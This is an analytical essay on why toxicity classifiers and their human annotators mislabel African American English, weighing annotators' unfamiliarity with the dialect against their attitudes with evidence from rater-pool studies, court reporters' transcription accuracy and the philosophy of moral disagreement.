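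Other comments divided the pools in the opposite direction. One commenter complained that a news story had left out that the killer was black and the victims white, and ended with "Jus' sayin'". All five African American raters called this toxic and no control rater did. Experience with such insinuations would help a reader notice this one. But all five LGBTQ raters and no control rater objected to a comment that called homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour. Understanding that claim requires no inside knowledge, so the raters probably differed in their standards.

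Goyal and colleagues chose these examples from the 100 comments with the largest differences, and even identical pools of raters would produce some such splits by chance. If every rater had a 30% chance of calling a comment toxic, then for about five comments per thousand, at least four of five control raters would call the comment toxic and none of five in-group raters would. The examples therefore show what disagreements can look like, but not how common each kind is.

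### Classifiers trained on each pool's labels

Goyal and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the relabelling test that Dixon's and Borkan's teams did not run. They trained one classifier on each pool's labels for the same comments and tested all three on template sentences with identity terms. Any difference between the classifiers must come from the labels or from chance in training.

The measure was BPSN AUC, which is low when a classifier rates harmless sentences containing a term as more toxic than toxic sentences without it. The classifier trained on the control pool's labels did relatively badly on "gay", "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim". The one trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels did better on "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", but only slightly better on "gay". The one trained on the African American pool's labels did better on "muslim" and worse on "gay" and "queer".

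If these differences are real, outsiders' labels account for some of the identity-term error. Changing the labellers reduced the error on "gay" only slightly, which fits the earlier evidence that the mix of training texts matters a great deal. Inside knowledge doesn't easily explain the results for "muslim", because neither pool was chosen for its knowledge of Muslims. Perhaps people who have experienced prejudice judge comments about other minorities differently. The "muslim" results could also be noise, since Goyal and colleagues trained one classifier per pool rather than ten, as Dixon's team did.

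Results for the same three classifiers also show how much measured performance can depend on whose labels count as correct. The table gives each classifier's AUC on three full test sets.

| Test | Control labels | LGBTQ labels | African American labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| News comments with ordinary crowd labels | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

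Of the three classifiers, the one trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels performed best on both sets of constructed sentences, which had labels fixed in advance. It performed worst on news comments labelled by ordinary crowd workers, so a developer who tested only on those comments would have rejected it.

### Activists and amateurs

A 2016 study by Zeerak Waseem is the clearest case of knowledgeable raters labelling less content as racist or sexist. It compared feminist and anti-racist activists with amateurs recruited without selection criteria. Goyal and colleagues write in their summary that the amateurs were more likely to "mislabel" content as racist or sexist. Chance and colleagues add that this happened even though both groups had received training.

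Using the word "mislabel" assumes that the activists were right. They may well have been, but they may also have defined racism and sexism more narrowly than the amateurs, who perhaps applied those labels to anything unpleasant about race or women. In that case, the difference would come from the activists' better knowledge of the concepts rather than of a community's language.

The activists' expertise also didn't solve the problem with AAE, since the gap between the dialects remained in Davidson's audit of their labels. The activists may have misread AAE, or the gap may have come from which tweets they were given to label.

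In 2021, Savannah Larimore and colleagues compared how White and non-White annotators rated a fairly small set of tweets. According to Goyal and colleagues, the two groups' ratings differed, especially on topics such as police brutality and antiracist politics. But "non-White" combines people from many communities, most of whom have no special reason to know AAE. People who know the same facts also often disagree about police brutality.

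### Community experts and trained students

Insiders can also label far more text as harmful. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2022) studied 1,851 tweets with images by 173 users connected to a young gang member in Chicago, hoping to train a system to detect aggression and grief among young people involved with gangs. Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018) had warned in an earlier paper on the project, *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, that algorithms cannot accurately interpret the offline context of such posts.

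A violence prevention organisation in Chicago found two local experts to serve as annotators, an African American man from the community and an African American woman who did outreach work there. The other two annotators were graduate students in social work, one African American and one White. The students studied local history and gang rivalries, spent a week observing twenty of the Twitter users, and practised on 100 posts. The researchers didn't train the experts in how to define the labels, because they wanted to learn from the experts' own definitions.

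| Share of tweets with the label | Student 1 | Student 2 | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 2.9% | 4.8% | 13.4% | 20.3% |
| Loss | 15.9% | 15.3% | 18.6% | 11.8% |
| Substance use | 11.7% | 17.2% | 12.6% | 12.3% |

The students and experts largely agreed about loss and substance use. But the experts saw aggression several times as often as the students, and in about 95% of the disagreements about aggression, the experts were the ones who saw it.

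The experts' knowledge explains part of the disagreement. The groups disagreed about aggression in 19% of all tweets, but in about 42% of the 572 tweets that showed a hand gesture. In interviews, the experts explained that "throwing up" a gang's sign expresses affiliation, while "throwing down" the sign expresses disrespect. The students had missed the significance of this difference despite their training. Taking a majority vote among more students probably wouldn't have helped, because they would have lacked the same knowledge.

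But Patton and colleagues also suggest two reasons unrelated to knowledge. If an expert overlooks a threat, someone they know could die, so experts may prefer to label too many tweets as aggressive rather than too few. The students may have tried to avoid reinforcing a stereotype about young Black people. The missing definitions could matter too, since the experts may have meant something broader by "aggression".

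The students were sometimes quicker than the experts to label substance use. When the two groups disagreed about that label and the image showed a joint, only the students had applied it in about 95% of cases. The students also sometimes misunderstood "asl", which these Twitter users wrote for "as hell". So outsiders can miss threats and can also read too much into tweets, depending on what they are looking for.

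The study had only four annotators, so the percentages could be quite different with other people. It also concerned aggression in images and text, not toxicity in text alone. It still helps separate group membership from expertise. One of the students was African American, like the experts, yet both students labelled aggression far less often than either expert. Being African American did not by itself give a student the local knowledge of someone who had worked or lived in that part of Chicago.

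### Disagreement within communities

Researchers who hire insiders must also decide which insiders' judgments to use. All the annotators in Chance and colleagues' study of reclaimed slurs were insiders. The shares in this table come from the paper's appendix, which lists their "yes" and "no" answers about the 100 posts for each slur.

| Slur | Annotators | Would report if the author is in-group | Would report if the author is out-group | Agreement, in-group author | Agreement, out-group author |
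|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | 6 | 24% | 54% | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| f-word | 6 | 29% | 56% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| b-word | 9 | 41% | 56% | 0.20 | 0.25 |

(One passage on recruitment swaps the numbers of annotators for the f-word and b-word. The totals confirm the numbers above, because the appendix accounts for 600 answers per question about the f-word and 900 about the b-word.)

The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often annotators actually disagree with how often they would disagree if they gave the same answers at random:

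$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the n-word with an in-group author, two random answers would differ about 37% of the time (2 × 0.24 × 0.76). The alpha was 0.17, so two Black annotators typically disagreed on about 30% of these posts. With an out-group author, they disagreed on slightly more than half.

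The annotators agreed somewhat better on whether a post was derogatory, with alphas between 0.19 and 0.33. They agreed very little on whether and how the author was reclaiming the slur. All of them gave the same answer for only 3% to 7% of the posts, and that answer was almost always that the author wasn't reclaiming it.

When annotators disagree this much, how a developer combines their answers can matter as much as who the annotators are. For n-word posts with an imagined in-group author, the distance between Perspective's scores and the annotators' labels was 0.27 if a single "yes" was enough to label a post as hate speech, and 0.74 if the label required a majority.

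Some of the disagreement comes from the short texts, which gave annotators little information about what the author meant. Personal history matters too, as seven of the annotators explained in interviews. One, who is trans, did not feel entitled to reclaim the f-word and associated it more with gay men. Another grew up in Nigeria, where the f-word was more common than the n-word. Both people interviewed about the b-word first encountered it as an insult to women and came across the friendly use later, at college and on social media. More information about the slur wouldn't necessarily make these annotators agree.

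The sample is also unusual. Chance and colleagues recruited through networks of AI researchers and do not claim that their annotators represent the wider communities. Some of the annotators had learned English as a second language. An annotator can therefore belong to the Black community and know a great deal about hate speech research without being particularly familiar with AAE.

No outsiders labelled these posts, so the study can't show whether insiders would report fewer of them. Its only related evidence is the comparison with Perspective described in the priming section. Perspective's scores for n-word posts were much closer to the answers about an out-group author than to those about an in-group author. For the f-word, the average distances were almost equal (0.30 for an out-group author and 0.31 for an in-group author). For the b-word, the scores were slightly closer to the answers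 about an in-group author (0.18, compared with 0.22 for an out-group author).

The result for the n-word would fit Perspective's annotators having imagined a hostile stranger behind every post, but it could also have a simpler cause, a skewed sample of training texts, whatever the annotators knew. Perspective scored every n-word post at 0.40 or higher, and annotators wanted to report 54% of the posts with an out-group author but only 24% with an in-group author. A program trained on a skewed sample could give every n-word post a score of 0.6, regardless of the rest of the text, and its scores would also be closer to the answers about out-group authors.

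### How well people understand AAE

None of these comparisons measured whether raters understand AAE. The best evidence on that comes from American court reporters, who transcribe testimony. In *Testifying While Black* (2026, first appeared in 2019), Jones, Kalbfeld and colleagues point out that court reporters must transcribe with 95% or 98% accuracy to be certified, but the test doesn't include nonstandard dialects.

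The researchers played recordings of 83 everyday AAE sentences to 27 certified court reporters in Philadelphia. According to Vice, the sentences came from nine native speakers in Philadelphia, Jersey City and Harlem, and the reporters' average accuracy was 82.9%. Language Magazine reports that the court reporters transcribed 59.5% of the sentences correctly and that 11% of the transcriptions made no sense.

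The 82.9% presumably counts words. If the reporters' mistakes had fallen on random words, they would have got even a five-word sentence right only about 39% of the time (0.829⁵). They got well over half of the sentences right, so the mistakes must have clustered in particular sentences, as you would expect if certain constructions or pronunciations caused most of the trouble. A press release that Science Codex republished names AAE's grammar and sound patterns as causes, along with accents that reflect Philadelphia's residential segregation.

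Jones and colleagues also asked the reporters to paraphrase what they had heard. According to Language Magazine, the reporters couldn't do so 77% of the time. Someone can transcribe a sentence correctly without understanding it, so the paraphrases are more relevant to annotation than the transcriptions.

This strongly suggests that many annotators would also misunderstand some AAE. Court reporters transcribe speech professionally, and those in Philadelphia have probably heard more AAE than crowd workers in Venezuela. But annotators read tweets rather than listen to recordings, so they don't have to cope with an unfamiliar accent and can reread the text, though they may have to work out spellings such as "iont".

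The study also gives a reason not to use race as a measure of familiarity. According to Penn Today's *How to think about African-American English*, the reporters got about 60% of the sentences right regardless of race or experience. With only 27 reporters, the study could have missed a moderate difference between Black and White reporters. But if Black professionals don't reliably understand AAE better than their White colleagues, a pool of African American raters could include many people who misread it. That may help explain why Black and White annotators haven't differed significantly in how offensive they find AAE tweets.

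Jones and colleagues did not ask whether any sentence was offensive, and people can misunderstand a sentence without finding it toxic. Someone who thinks "Sue BIN singing" means that Sue started a moment ago is wrong about the timing but has no reason to object. Misunderstanding is a more plausible cause of a toxic label when a phrase has a second, ruder reading, as "his ass" does.

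## Annotators' attitudes as a rival explanation

An annotator can understand an AAE tweet and still mark it as toxic because they dislike swearing, the dialect or the people who speak it. Maarten Sap, who led the 2019 priming experiment, tested this possibility with a partly new team in *Annotators with Attitudes*. In two online studies, American crowd workers rated posts and answered questions about their beliefs, so that the researchers could see whether people with particular beliefs rated AAE posts as more toxic.

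### The attitude scales

Participants answered each question from 1 to 5, rating either how much they agreed with a statement or how important a principle was in their lives. The researchers expected every scale in this table except the one on free speech to predict ratings of AAE.

| Scale | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | Denial of racial inequality, resentment of minorities | "Discrimination against racial minorities is no longer a problem in the United States." |
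| Traditionalism | Attachment to established norms | "Honoring parents and elders, showing respect." |
| Language purism | Belief in one correct English | "There exists such a thing as good proper English." |
| Free speech | Support for leaving offensive speech unrestricted | "People should be allowed to say things that others may consider offensive." |

The statements about racist beliefs come from the Modern Racism Scale, which John McConahay published in 1986. The researchers wrote the language purism scale themselves. They also measured empathy, altruism and the belief that hate speech does harm, but none of these predicted ratings of AAE in either study.

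No statement on any scale mentions AAE. The purism scale comes closest, but its statements are mainly about grammar and spelling errors. Whether someone counts "he be" as an error depends partly on whether they know that it follows a rule, so even this scale may not measure attitude alone.

### Five AAE posts without swearing

For the first study, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. About 85% of the raters were White and 13% Black, and 59% were liberal and 29% conservative. Five posts were in AAE (one begins "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off"), five contained swear words, and five expressed prejudice against Black people (for example, "I don't like black doctors, it's just my preference"). The researchers chose posts that fitted only one category, so the AAE posts were neither profane nor prejudiced.

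Participants rated how offensive each post seemed to them, how offensive it could be to anyone, and how racist it was. The researchers averaged the first two ratings into an offensiveness score.

No attitude predicted how offensive people found the AAE posts. People with more racist beliefs rated these posts as slightly more racist, with a correlation of 0.089. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that racist beliefs statistically account for, which is less than 1%. People with more racist beliefs also rated the anti-Black posts as less offensive (a correlation of −0.513, or 26% of the variation) and less racist (−0.574, or 33%). Racist beliefs were therefore much more strongly related to how people rated anti-Black posts than to how they rated inoffensive AAE.

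Even the 0.089 could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that five characteristics (being White, being conservative, racist beliefs, traditionalism and language purism) would raise ratings of AAE, and they had two ratings to test, which makes ten comparisons. If none of the predictions were true and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

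and this was the only one of the ten that reached the usual 5% threshold.

Low ratings could also explain the small correlations. Participants found the AAE posts less offensive than the ones with swear words and far less offensive than the anti-Black ones. If nearly everyone gives a post a low rating, there is little variation for any attitude to predict.

An exploratory comparison also suggests that prejudice is not the whole explanation. Participants rated the AAE posts as slightly more racist than the posts with swear words, but the difference was significant only among White participants and among liberals. Liberals scored much lower on racist beliefs than conservatives did. The Black and conservative groups were smaller, though, so a similar difference would have been harder to detect in them.

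### AAE posts with swear words and slurs

The second study was closer to ordinary annotation work. It used 571 posts, of which Blodgett's dialect estimator had identified 270 as AAE. These came from the Founta collection, and some contained swear words or slurs. A smaller group of 173 people rated the posts, with two White conservatives, two White liberals and two Black annotators assigned to each one. The researchers also shortened each attitude scale to a single question.

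Because annotators rated different numbers of posts, the researchers used a mixed-effects model, which gives every annotator a separate baseline:

$$\text{rating}_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta \cdot \text{attitude}_i + u_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *i* is the annotator and *j* the post. The term *u* is the annotator's general tendency to give high or low ratings, and *ε* is the variation the model doesn't explain. The coefficient *β* measures how much ratings rise with the attitude.

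The table gives the AAE results from both studies. The first study's figures are correlations and the second's are *β* coefficients, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. A dash means no significant association, and an asterisk marks a result that just missed significance.

| Characteristic | Study 1, offensive | Study 1, racist | Study 2, offensive | Study 2, racist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | – | 0.089 | 0.133\* | – |
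| Conservatism | – | 0.076\* | 0.143 | 0.206 |
| Traditionalism | – | – | 0.137 | 0.110\* |
| Free speech | – | – | – | 0.217 |
| Language purism | – | – | – | – |

Conservatism is the most consistent predictor. The link with racist beliefs appears for one rating in the first study and falls just short of significance for the other rating in the second. Yet the paper's abstract gives the two equal weight, and Sabadin and colleagues (2026) repeat that annotators with more racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic, without saying how small the association was.

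The paper doesn't state the units of the coefficients, but 0.143 is a small shift whether it is measured in rating points or standard deviations. The contrast with anti-Black posts was also much weaker this time. Racist beliefs had a coefficient of −0.131 for the offensiveness of anti-Black posts, about the same size as the 0.133 for AAE.

### Objecting to the swearing or to the dialect

Swearing could explain why conservatism and traditionalism predicted offence at AAE in the second study but not in the first. Only the second study's AAE posts could contain swear words. In the first study, both characteristics correlated with offence at the five posts that contained swear words, none of which were in AAE (0.252 for traditionalism and 0.171 for conservatism). The researchers didn't report results for the second study's AAE posts without swear words, which would have shown whether the association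 remained.

If this is right, some annotators label more AAE as toxic without misreading it or thinking less of Black people. An annotator who objects to every swear word will mark more AAE tweets as toxic, since the AAE tweets in Davidson's audit contained more swear words. This would be a difference in standards, which explaining the dialect wouldn't change.

But objections to swearing can't explain all the results. Supporters of unrestricted speech rated the AAE posts as more racist, and they have no obvious reason to be strict about profanity.

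More conservative annotators rated posts with the in-group form of the n-word as considerably more racist, and the coefficient, 0.465, was the largest for AAE. The same rating could have different causes. Some annotators may not have known that many AAE speakers treat the form as a separate word. Others may have known this and still believed, like the writer H. Lewis Smith, that nobody should use it. The researchers suggest a third possibility, "colorblind racism", in which people consider any mention of race to be racist.

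It is also hard to tell which attitude matters, because the researchers tested one attitude at a time and the attitudes overlap. In the first study, conservatism had a correlation of 0.703 with racist beliefs and 0.531 with traditionalism. A model that included several attitudes at once could have shown, for example, whether conservatism predicts anything beyond traditionalism.

The researchers also compared these ratings with Perspective's scores from October 2021. For AAE posts, the scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of annotators high in language purism than with those of annotators low in it, a difference of 0.14. They also correlated slightly more strongly with White annotators' ratings than with Black annotators' ratings, but this difference of 0.08 wasn't quite significant. The biggest difference, 0.22, was between women and men, and the researchers don't explain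 it. They called the comparison a pilot, and it can't show who labelled Perspective's training data.

### Why Black and White annotators gave similar ratings

A simple version of the knowledge explanation predicts that White annotators, who on average know AAE less well, will find it more offensive than Black annotators do. The researchers also expected a racial difference but found no significant one in either study. In the first, offensiveness ratings differed by 0.14 standard deviations.

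With about 83 Black and 545 White participants, the standard error of that difference is roughly

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{83} + \tfrac{1}{545}} \approx 0.12$$

so the data are compatible with a true difference anywhere from about −0.09 to 0.37. In the paper's tables, a positive number means higher ratings from Black participants. If that also applies here, White participants could have rated the AAE posts as at most about 0.09 standard deviations more offensive, which would be a very small effect.

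This is a problem for the simple version of the unfamiliarity explanation, but the choice of posts limits its force. Three research assistants had to agree on a post's category before it could be included in the first study, and they also judged whether it was offensive to minorities. Posts that people easily misread were therefore likely to be excluded. The researchers also counted "ass" as vulgar, so the five AAE posts could not have included a sentence like "I saw his ass yesterday", even though that construction is one of the most likely to mislead someone who doesn't know the dialect.

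The second study did include profane AAE, but only about 35 of its annotators were Black, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

Race is also a poor measure of dialect competence, as the court reporters' results suggest. The researchers mention that Black Americans differ in how they view AAE and that more people who aren't Black now use it on social media, but they didn't ask participants whether they spoke or understood it. A null result for race therefore can't show that familiarity makes no difference. Black and White annotators also sometimes disagree about other kinds of text. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), annotators from outside the group rated content targeting Black people as more toxic than Black annotators did.

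### How people judge speakers of AAE

Linguists have studied attitudes to dialects for decades with the matched-guise technique, in which one speaker records the same passage in two dialects and listeners judge the person they hear. Because the voice is the same, any difference in their judgements should come from the dialect. According to *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, such studies have found that listeners identify AAE speakers as Black more often than chance and attach racial stereotypes to them, even when they haven't been told the speaker's race.

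For *Dialect on Trial* (2022), a 32-year-old African American professor recorded an account of his weekend that resembled an alibi, once in AAE and once in mainstream American English. Each of 116 students heard one version. Those who heard the AAE version thought he was less educated and more likely to be in a gang, but they found him about as credible and trustworthy as the other students did.

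Teachers' judgements are closer to annotation, since teachers also evaluate what someone has said. Chapman (2002) found that teachers had lower expectations of students who spoke AAE. Attitudes were especially negative among White teachers with less developed racial identities (a psychological measure of how people understand their own race). Years of teaching made no difference, which suggests that contact with AAE speakers alone didn't improve these attitudes, although experienced teachers in mostly White schools may have had little such contact.

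In *When Ebony and Malik Share Stories in School* (Gardner-Neblett, Ramos and De Marco, 2025), 238 White teachers evaluated children's stories in either AAE or standard English. They judged the AAE stories more harshly, whether the story was good or bad, and were more likely to recommend extra help. They criticised the children's grammar and vocabulary but rarely mentioned dialect. Their comments are compatible with either a lack of knowledge, if they didn't recognise AAE and saw only mistakes, or an attitude, if they recognised it and considered it bad English.

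Lee, Hutchens and colleagues (2022), in *Do they speak like me?*, got a weaker result in an experiment on Mechanical Turk, where many annotators work. They showed 282 people a video of a virtual Black doctor who spoke in either AAE or standard English. The dialect had no significant direct effect on what people thought of him. Those who heard AAE were less likely to feel that he spoke like them, and people who felt less similarity rated him lower, but this indirect effect was small. The two versions sounded almost equally White to participants, so the AAE may have been mild.

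These studies make it plausible that attitudes to AAE influence toxicity labels, but they don't show that this happens, because participants judged a speaker's education, ability or character rather than whether a sentence was abusive. An annotator can think that a tweet's author is uneducated and still label the tweet harmless.

### Attitudes and familiarity go together

Even when an annotator's attitude predicts toxic labels, the cause could be unfamiliarity with the dialect. People who have more contact with a group tend to know more about how its members speak, and often like them more. *Comprehension under threat*, a study of Cantonese and Putonghua speakers, cites research in which contact made listeners more familiar with an accent and less biased against it, and other research in which people with more positive contact felt less threatened by the group. If the same is true of AAE,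 an annotator with racist beliefs is also likely to know less about the dialect.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that racist beliefs have a correlation of 0.3 with unfamiliarity, unfamiliarity has a correlation of 0.3 with toxic ratings, and the beliefs themselves have no effect on ratings. Racist beliefs would still correlate with the ratings at

$$0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.09$$

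which is almost exactly the 0.089 from the first study. The example works equally well in reverse. If racist beliefs caused the high ratings, unfamiliarity would appear to predict them even if it had no effect.

The same reasoning is much less convincing for anti-Black posts. For ignorance alone to produce a correlation of −0.513, both correlations in the example would have to be about 0.72 in magnitude. Also, "I don't like black doctors" contains nothing for an outsider to misunderstand.

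The scale for racist beliefs may partly measure missing knowledge, since whether discrimination is still a problem is a factual question. According to *The Marley Hypothesis*, White Americans perceive less racism than Black Americans partly because they know less about its history. The evidence is mixed. *Ignorance of History and Perceptions of Racism* repeated the test twice and found no significant difference in historical knowledge between Black and White participants. But *Ignorance of History and Political Differences in Perception of Racism* (2022) found that, among 463 White Americans, Republicans knew less about historical racism than Democrats and perceived less racism. Knowing history isn't the same as knowing AAE, but this political difference in knowledge is a reason not to treat political leaning as a pure measure of values.

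Familiarity with AAE doesn't guarantee a favourable attitude to it. A student study, *Parents' Perspectives on AAE use and how they Communicate those Perspectives*, found that even parents who speak AAE may prefer that they and their children use general American English. In *Data Caricatures* (2025), annotators agreed well on whether a text was in AAE, with a kappa of 0.75 when the researchers reduced the answers to yes or no. They agreed much less on whether the language was appropriate, with a kappa of 0.19. The researchers had expected this, because people's attitudes to language affect what they consider appropriate. Much of the disagreement might therefore remain even if annotators were taught to recognise the dialect.

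To separate the effects of unfamiliarity and attitudes, researchers need to measure both in the same people. Evans, Munson and Edwards (2018), in *Does Speaker Race Affect the Assessment of Children's Speech Accuracy?*, did this for pronunciation. Speech therapists and untrained listeners heard children say words that AAE speakers pronounce differently, such as "cold" without the "d", and rated the pronunciation as more accurate when they saw an African American child's face than when they saw a White child's. The researchers also measured listeners' knowledge of AAE and their attitudes to AAE and race, and neither predicted the ratings.

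So listeners made allowances for the child's apparent race, much as annotators did in the priming experiment, and those who knew more about AAE didn't do so noticeably more. The existing questionnaires may be poor measures, though. Judging whether a child said "cold" correctly also differs from judging whether a tweet is offensive.

No study of toxicity labels seems to have measured both annotators' attitudes and their familiarity with the language they rate. *Who and What?* (2026) comes closer than most to explaining individual ratings because it asked annotators about each post as well as about themselves. The only characteristics that predicted toxicity ratings in every split of the data were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the post and whether they wanted it removed. General attitudes and demographics were less reliable predictors, which fits the small associations for AAE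 in Sap's two studies. But wanting a post removed is so close to calling it toxic that it hardly explains the rating. An annotator may also want a post removed either because they misread it or because they understood it and disapproved.

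## Whether the annotators lacked knowledge or held different values

Because familiarity with AAE and attitudes to it tend to go together, correlations alone can't show which of them leads annotators to mark harmless tweets as toxic. The priming experiment seems to offer a way around this, since the researchers gave annotators information and made no attempt to change their values. The argument for the knowledge explanation then has three steps:

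1. Annotators rated AAE tweets as less offensive when researchers gave them information about the tweets.
2. Information changes people's beliefs, not their values.
3. The higher ratings without the information therefore came from ignorance.

The first step holds only on average, because each worker saw only one version of the task. The argument also does not apply to the offensiveness that remained, which was most of it.

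The second step relies on the distinction between facts and values, which philosophers usually trace to David Hume. He held that facts alone can't settle what to approve of. Even if Hume was right, the conclusion doesn't follow as easily as it seems to.

### How beliefs and standards combine

Suppose an annotator isn't sure whether a tweet's author belongs to a community that uses a certain word in a friendly way. Write *q* for the probability the annotator gives to this, *a* for how offensive they would find the tweet from a member of the community, and *b* for how offensive they would find it from anyone else. A sensible rating is the average of *a* and *b*, weighted by their probabilities:

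$$\text{rating} = q\,a + (1-q)\,b$$

Here *q* is a belief, while *a* and *b* are the annotator's standards. If information raises *q* from *q*₀ to *q*₁, the rating changes by

$$(q_1 - q_0)(a - b)$$

A hypothetical annotator with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.8 at first thinks the author is equally likely to be a member or an outsider. Learning that the author is probably a member raises *q* from 0.5 to 0.9 and lowers the rating from 0.45 to 0.17. For an annotator who objects to the word whoever uses it, as the writer H. Lewis Smith does, *a* and *b* are equal, so the rating doesn't change. It also doesn't change for an annotator who recognised the dialect from the start, because *q* was already 0.9.

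A rating falls in this way only if the annotator learns something and also thinks the speaker's identity matters. So if the information in the priming experiment worked as intended, the result is evidence about the annotators' values as well as their knowledge. Some must already have believed that a word can be harmless from one person and offensive from another.

The fall in ratings also doesn't show that the first rating was a mistake. A rating of 0.45 was reasonable for an annotator who couldn't tell who was speaking. That annotator lacked information, while someone who takes "I saw his ass yesterday" as a remark about a man's body has a false belief about what the sentence means. Writers who blame "unfamiliarity" rarely say which of these they mean.

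Information can change some values, too. A person may object to "his ass" only because they think it degrades someone. Once they learn that it means "him", they no longer object, but they keep the more basic value that people shouldn't degrade each other. The second step of the argument is therefore plausible only for basic values.

### Five things an annotator may lack

"Knowledge of AAE" can mean several things, and an annotator may have some of them without the others.

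| What the annotator may lack | Example | Fact or evaluation? |
|---|---|---|
| The meaning of the words | "His ass" can mean "him". | Fact |
| Who is speaking | The author is a Black woman writing to a friend. | Fact |
| The community's convention | Many AAE speakers use the in-group n-word without contempt. | Fact |
| How hearers react | The author's friends would laugh, but a stranger might take offence. | Fact |
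| Insight into what is wrong or harmless | A friendly use of the word wrongs nobody. | Evaluation |

An annotator could learn everything in the first four rows without changing any of their basic values. Only the last row is about what deserves a toxic label, rather than what someone meant or how other people respond.

Annotators need different knowledge to judge different tweets. For "I saw his ass yesterday", knowing what the phrase means is nearly enough. A post in the study by Chance and colleagues paraphrased lyrics from the song "Self" by the rapper Noname, and a reader could understand every word without recognising the source.

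The priming instructions mainly covered who was speaking and the community's convention, rather than meanings or hearers' reactions. Sap and colleagues reported the convention by telling workers that some words "are considered harmless in African American English", but they also added a small judgement of their own, that such words are "usually less toxic" from a minority speaker. A worker could accept that the convention exists and still disagree that the words are less toxic.

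Workers may not have needed help identifying the speaker's race. *Annotators with Attitudes* suggests that annotators already associate AAE posts with Black authors. Its evidence is indirect, because it comes from the links between annotators' beliefs and their ratings, but the matched-guise studies also found that listeners often recognise AAE speakers as Black. If most workers had already guessed the author's race, *q* hardly changed, and the lower ratings must have come mostly from something else, such as the sentence about harmless words or the wish not to seem prejudiced.

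An annotator labeling "I am a gay man" has nothing to learn from the first three rows, and the only fact they could be missing is how readers will react.

### Predicting offence and taking offence

Workers in the priming experiment were asked whether a tweet could offend anyone and whether it offended them. The first question calls for a prediction about other people, and Sap and colleagues asked workers to answer it with "a broad set of people from different backgrounds" in mind. The second calls for a report of the worker's own reaction.

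In the control version, the share of workers' answers for AAE tweets that were "no" was 28 percentage points higher when the question was whether the tweet offended them than when it was whether it could offend anyone. In at least 28% of ratings, therefore, a worker took no offence but thought that someone else might. Those answers were guesses about strangers, so they are weak evidence of the workers' own standards. A classifier trained on them would learn to flag tweets that the annotators themselves didn't mind.

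Information about the dialect reliably changed only the predictions. This fits the reading that workers' beliefs changed while their values stayed the same, but the evidence that the information affected answers to the two questions differently is weak. The difference between the two drops is only about twice its standard error, using the same rough correction for repeated ratings as before, or somewhat more if workers' answers to the two questions were correlated. Information about the author's race also lowered both kinds of rating.

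Asking annotators whether a text offends them and whether it would offend others does not cleanly separate knowledge from values. Annotators can be offended because of a false belief, such as wrongly thinking that a speaker commented on someone's body. Their values can also affect their predictions, because people often guess how others will react by consulting their own feelings.

The instructions also listed a question about whether the tweet was intentionally offensive, but the paper gives no results for it. Those results would have helped separate lack of knowledge from different values, because an author's intention is a matter of fact that a worker can get wrong. A worker who answered that "I saw his ass yesterday" was meant to insult someone would almost certainly have misunderstood it. A worker who took offence even though they answered that its author meant none was more likely applying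 their own standard.

### Whether people who disagree are judging the same thing

Philosophers have discussed a more general form of this problem since antiquity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who observed that "the same thing is thought bad by one person and good by another" and concluded that nothing is good or bad by nature.

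In 1939 the psychologist Karl Duncker asked whether people who seem to value the same thing differently are really judging the same thing. His main example, as Ragsdale explains in *Beyond Relativism and Absolutism*, was lending money at interest, which people condemned in biblical times and accept today. Loans then usually went to people in desperate need, so a lender who charged interest was exploiting them. Under capitalism, a borrower often invests the loan and makes a profit, so it seems fair for the lender to receive a share. Duncker concluded that people judged lending differently because its meaning had changed, not because they had changed their minds about exploitation.

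If Duncker's account applies to annotation, two people may label "I saw his ass yesterday" differently because one reads it as a remark about a man's body and the other as a remark about meeting him, not because they hold different values.

The philosopher Richard Brandt held that a disagreement is basic only if people still judge an act differently when the act means the same to them. In *Hopi Ethics* (1954), he looked for such a disagreement. Hopi children tied captured birds to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long, and adults saw little wrong with it. Brandt checked whether the Hopi had different beliefs about the facts, for example that birds feel no pain, but found none that would account for the difference. He concluded that he and the Hopi valued animals' suffering differently.

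The dispute over the in-group n-word is closer to Brandt's case than to Duncker's. Smith knows how speakers use the word and what they mean by it, and he still thinks they shouldn't use it. Learning more about the convention is unlikely to change his mind. But his claim that a new ending changes only the word's pronunciation is partly linguistic, so the disagreement isn't purely about values.

In 2008, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued in *How to Argue about Disagreement* that some moral disagreements can't be explained by ignorance of other facts, self-interest or faulty reasoning. Their opponents, moral realists, believe that there are moral facts and often explain disagreement about them in these ways. Doris and Plakias cited studies in which White men from the American South were more ready than those from the North to excuse violence after an insult. They thought different factual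 beliefs were unlikely to account for this. Fitzpatrick, in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*, disputes their argument using hypotheses about how people acquire moral norms and make everyday moral judgements.

The knowledge explanation tries to explain away disagreement over toxicity labels, as moral realists do with moral disagreement. Assessing this explanation doesn't require deciding whether moral facts exist. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a University of Notre Dame dissertation, criticises the defence that people on both sides of moral disagreements share the same moral values. Someone who explains all toxic labels on AAE by ignorance makes a similar assumption about annotators, and has to show that the annotators share the relevant values.

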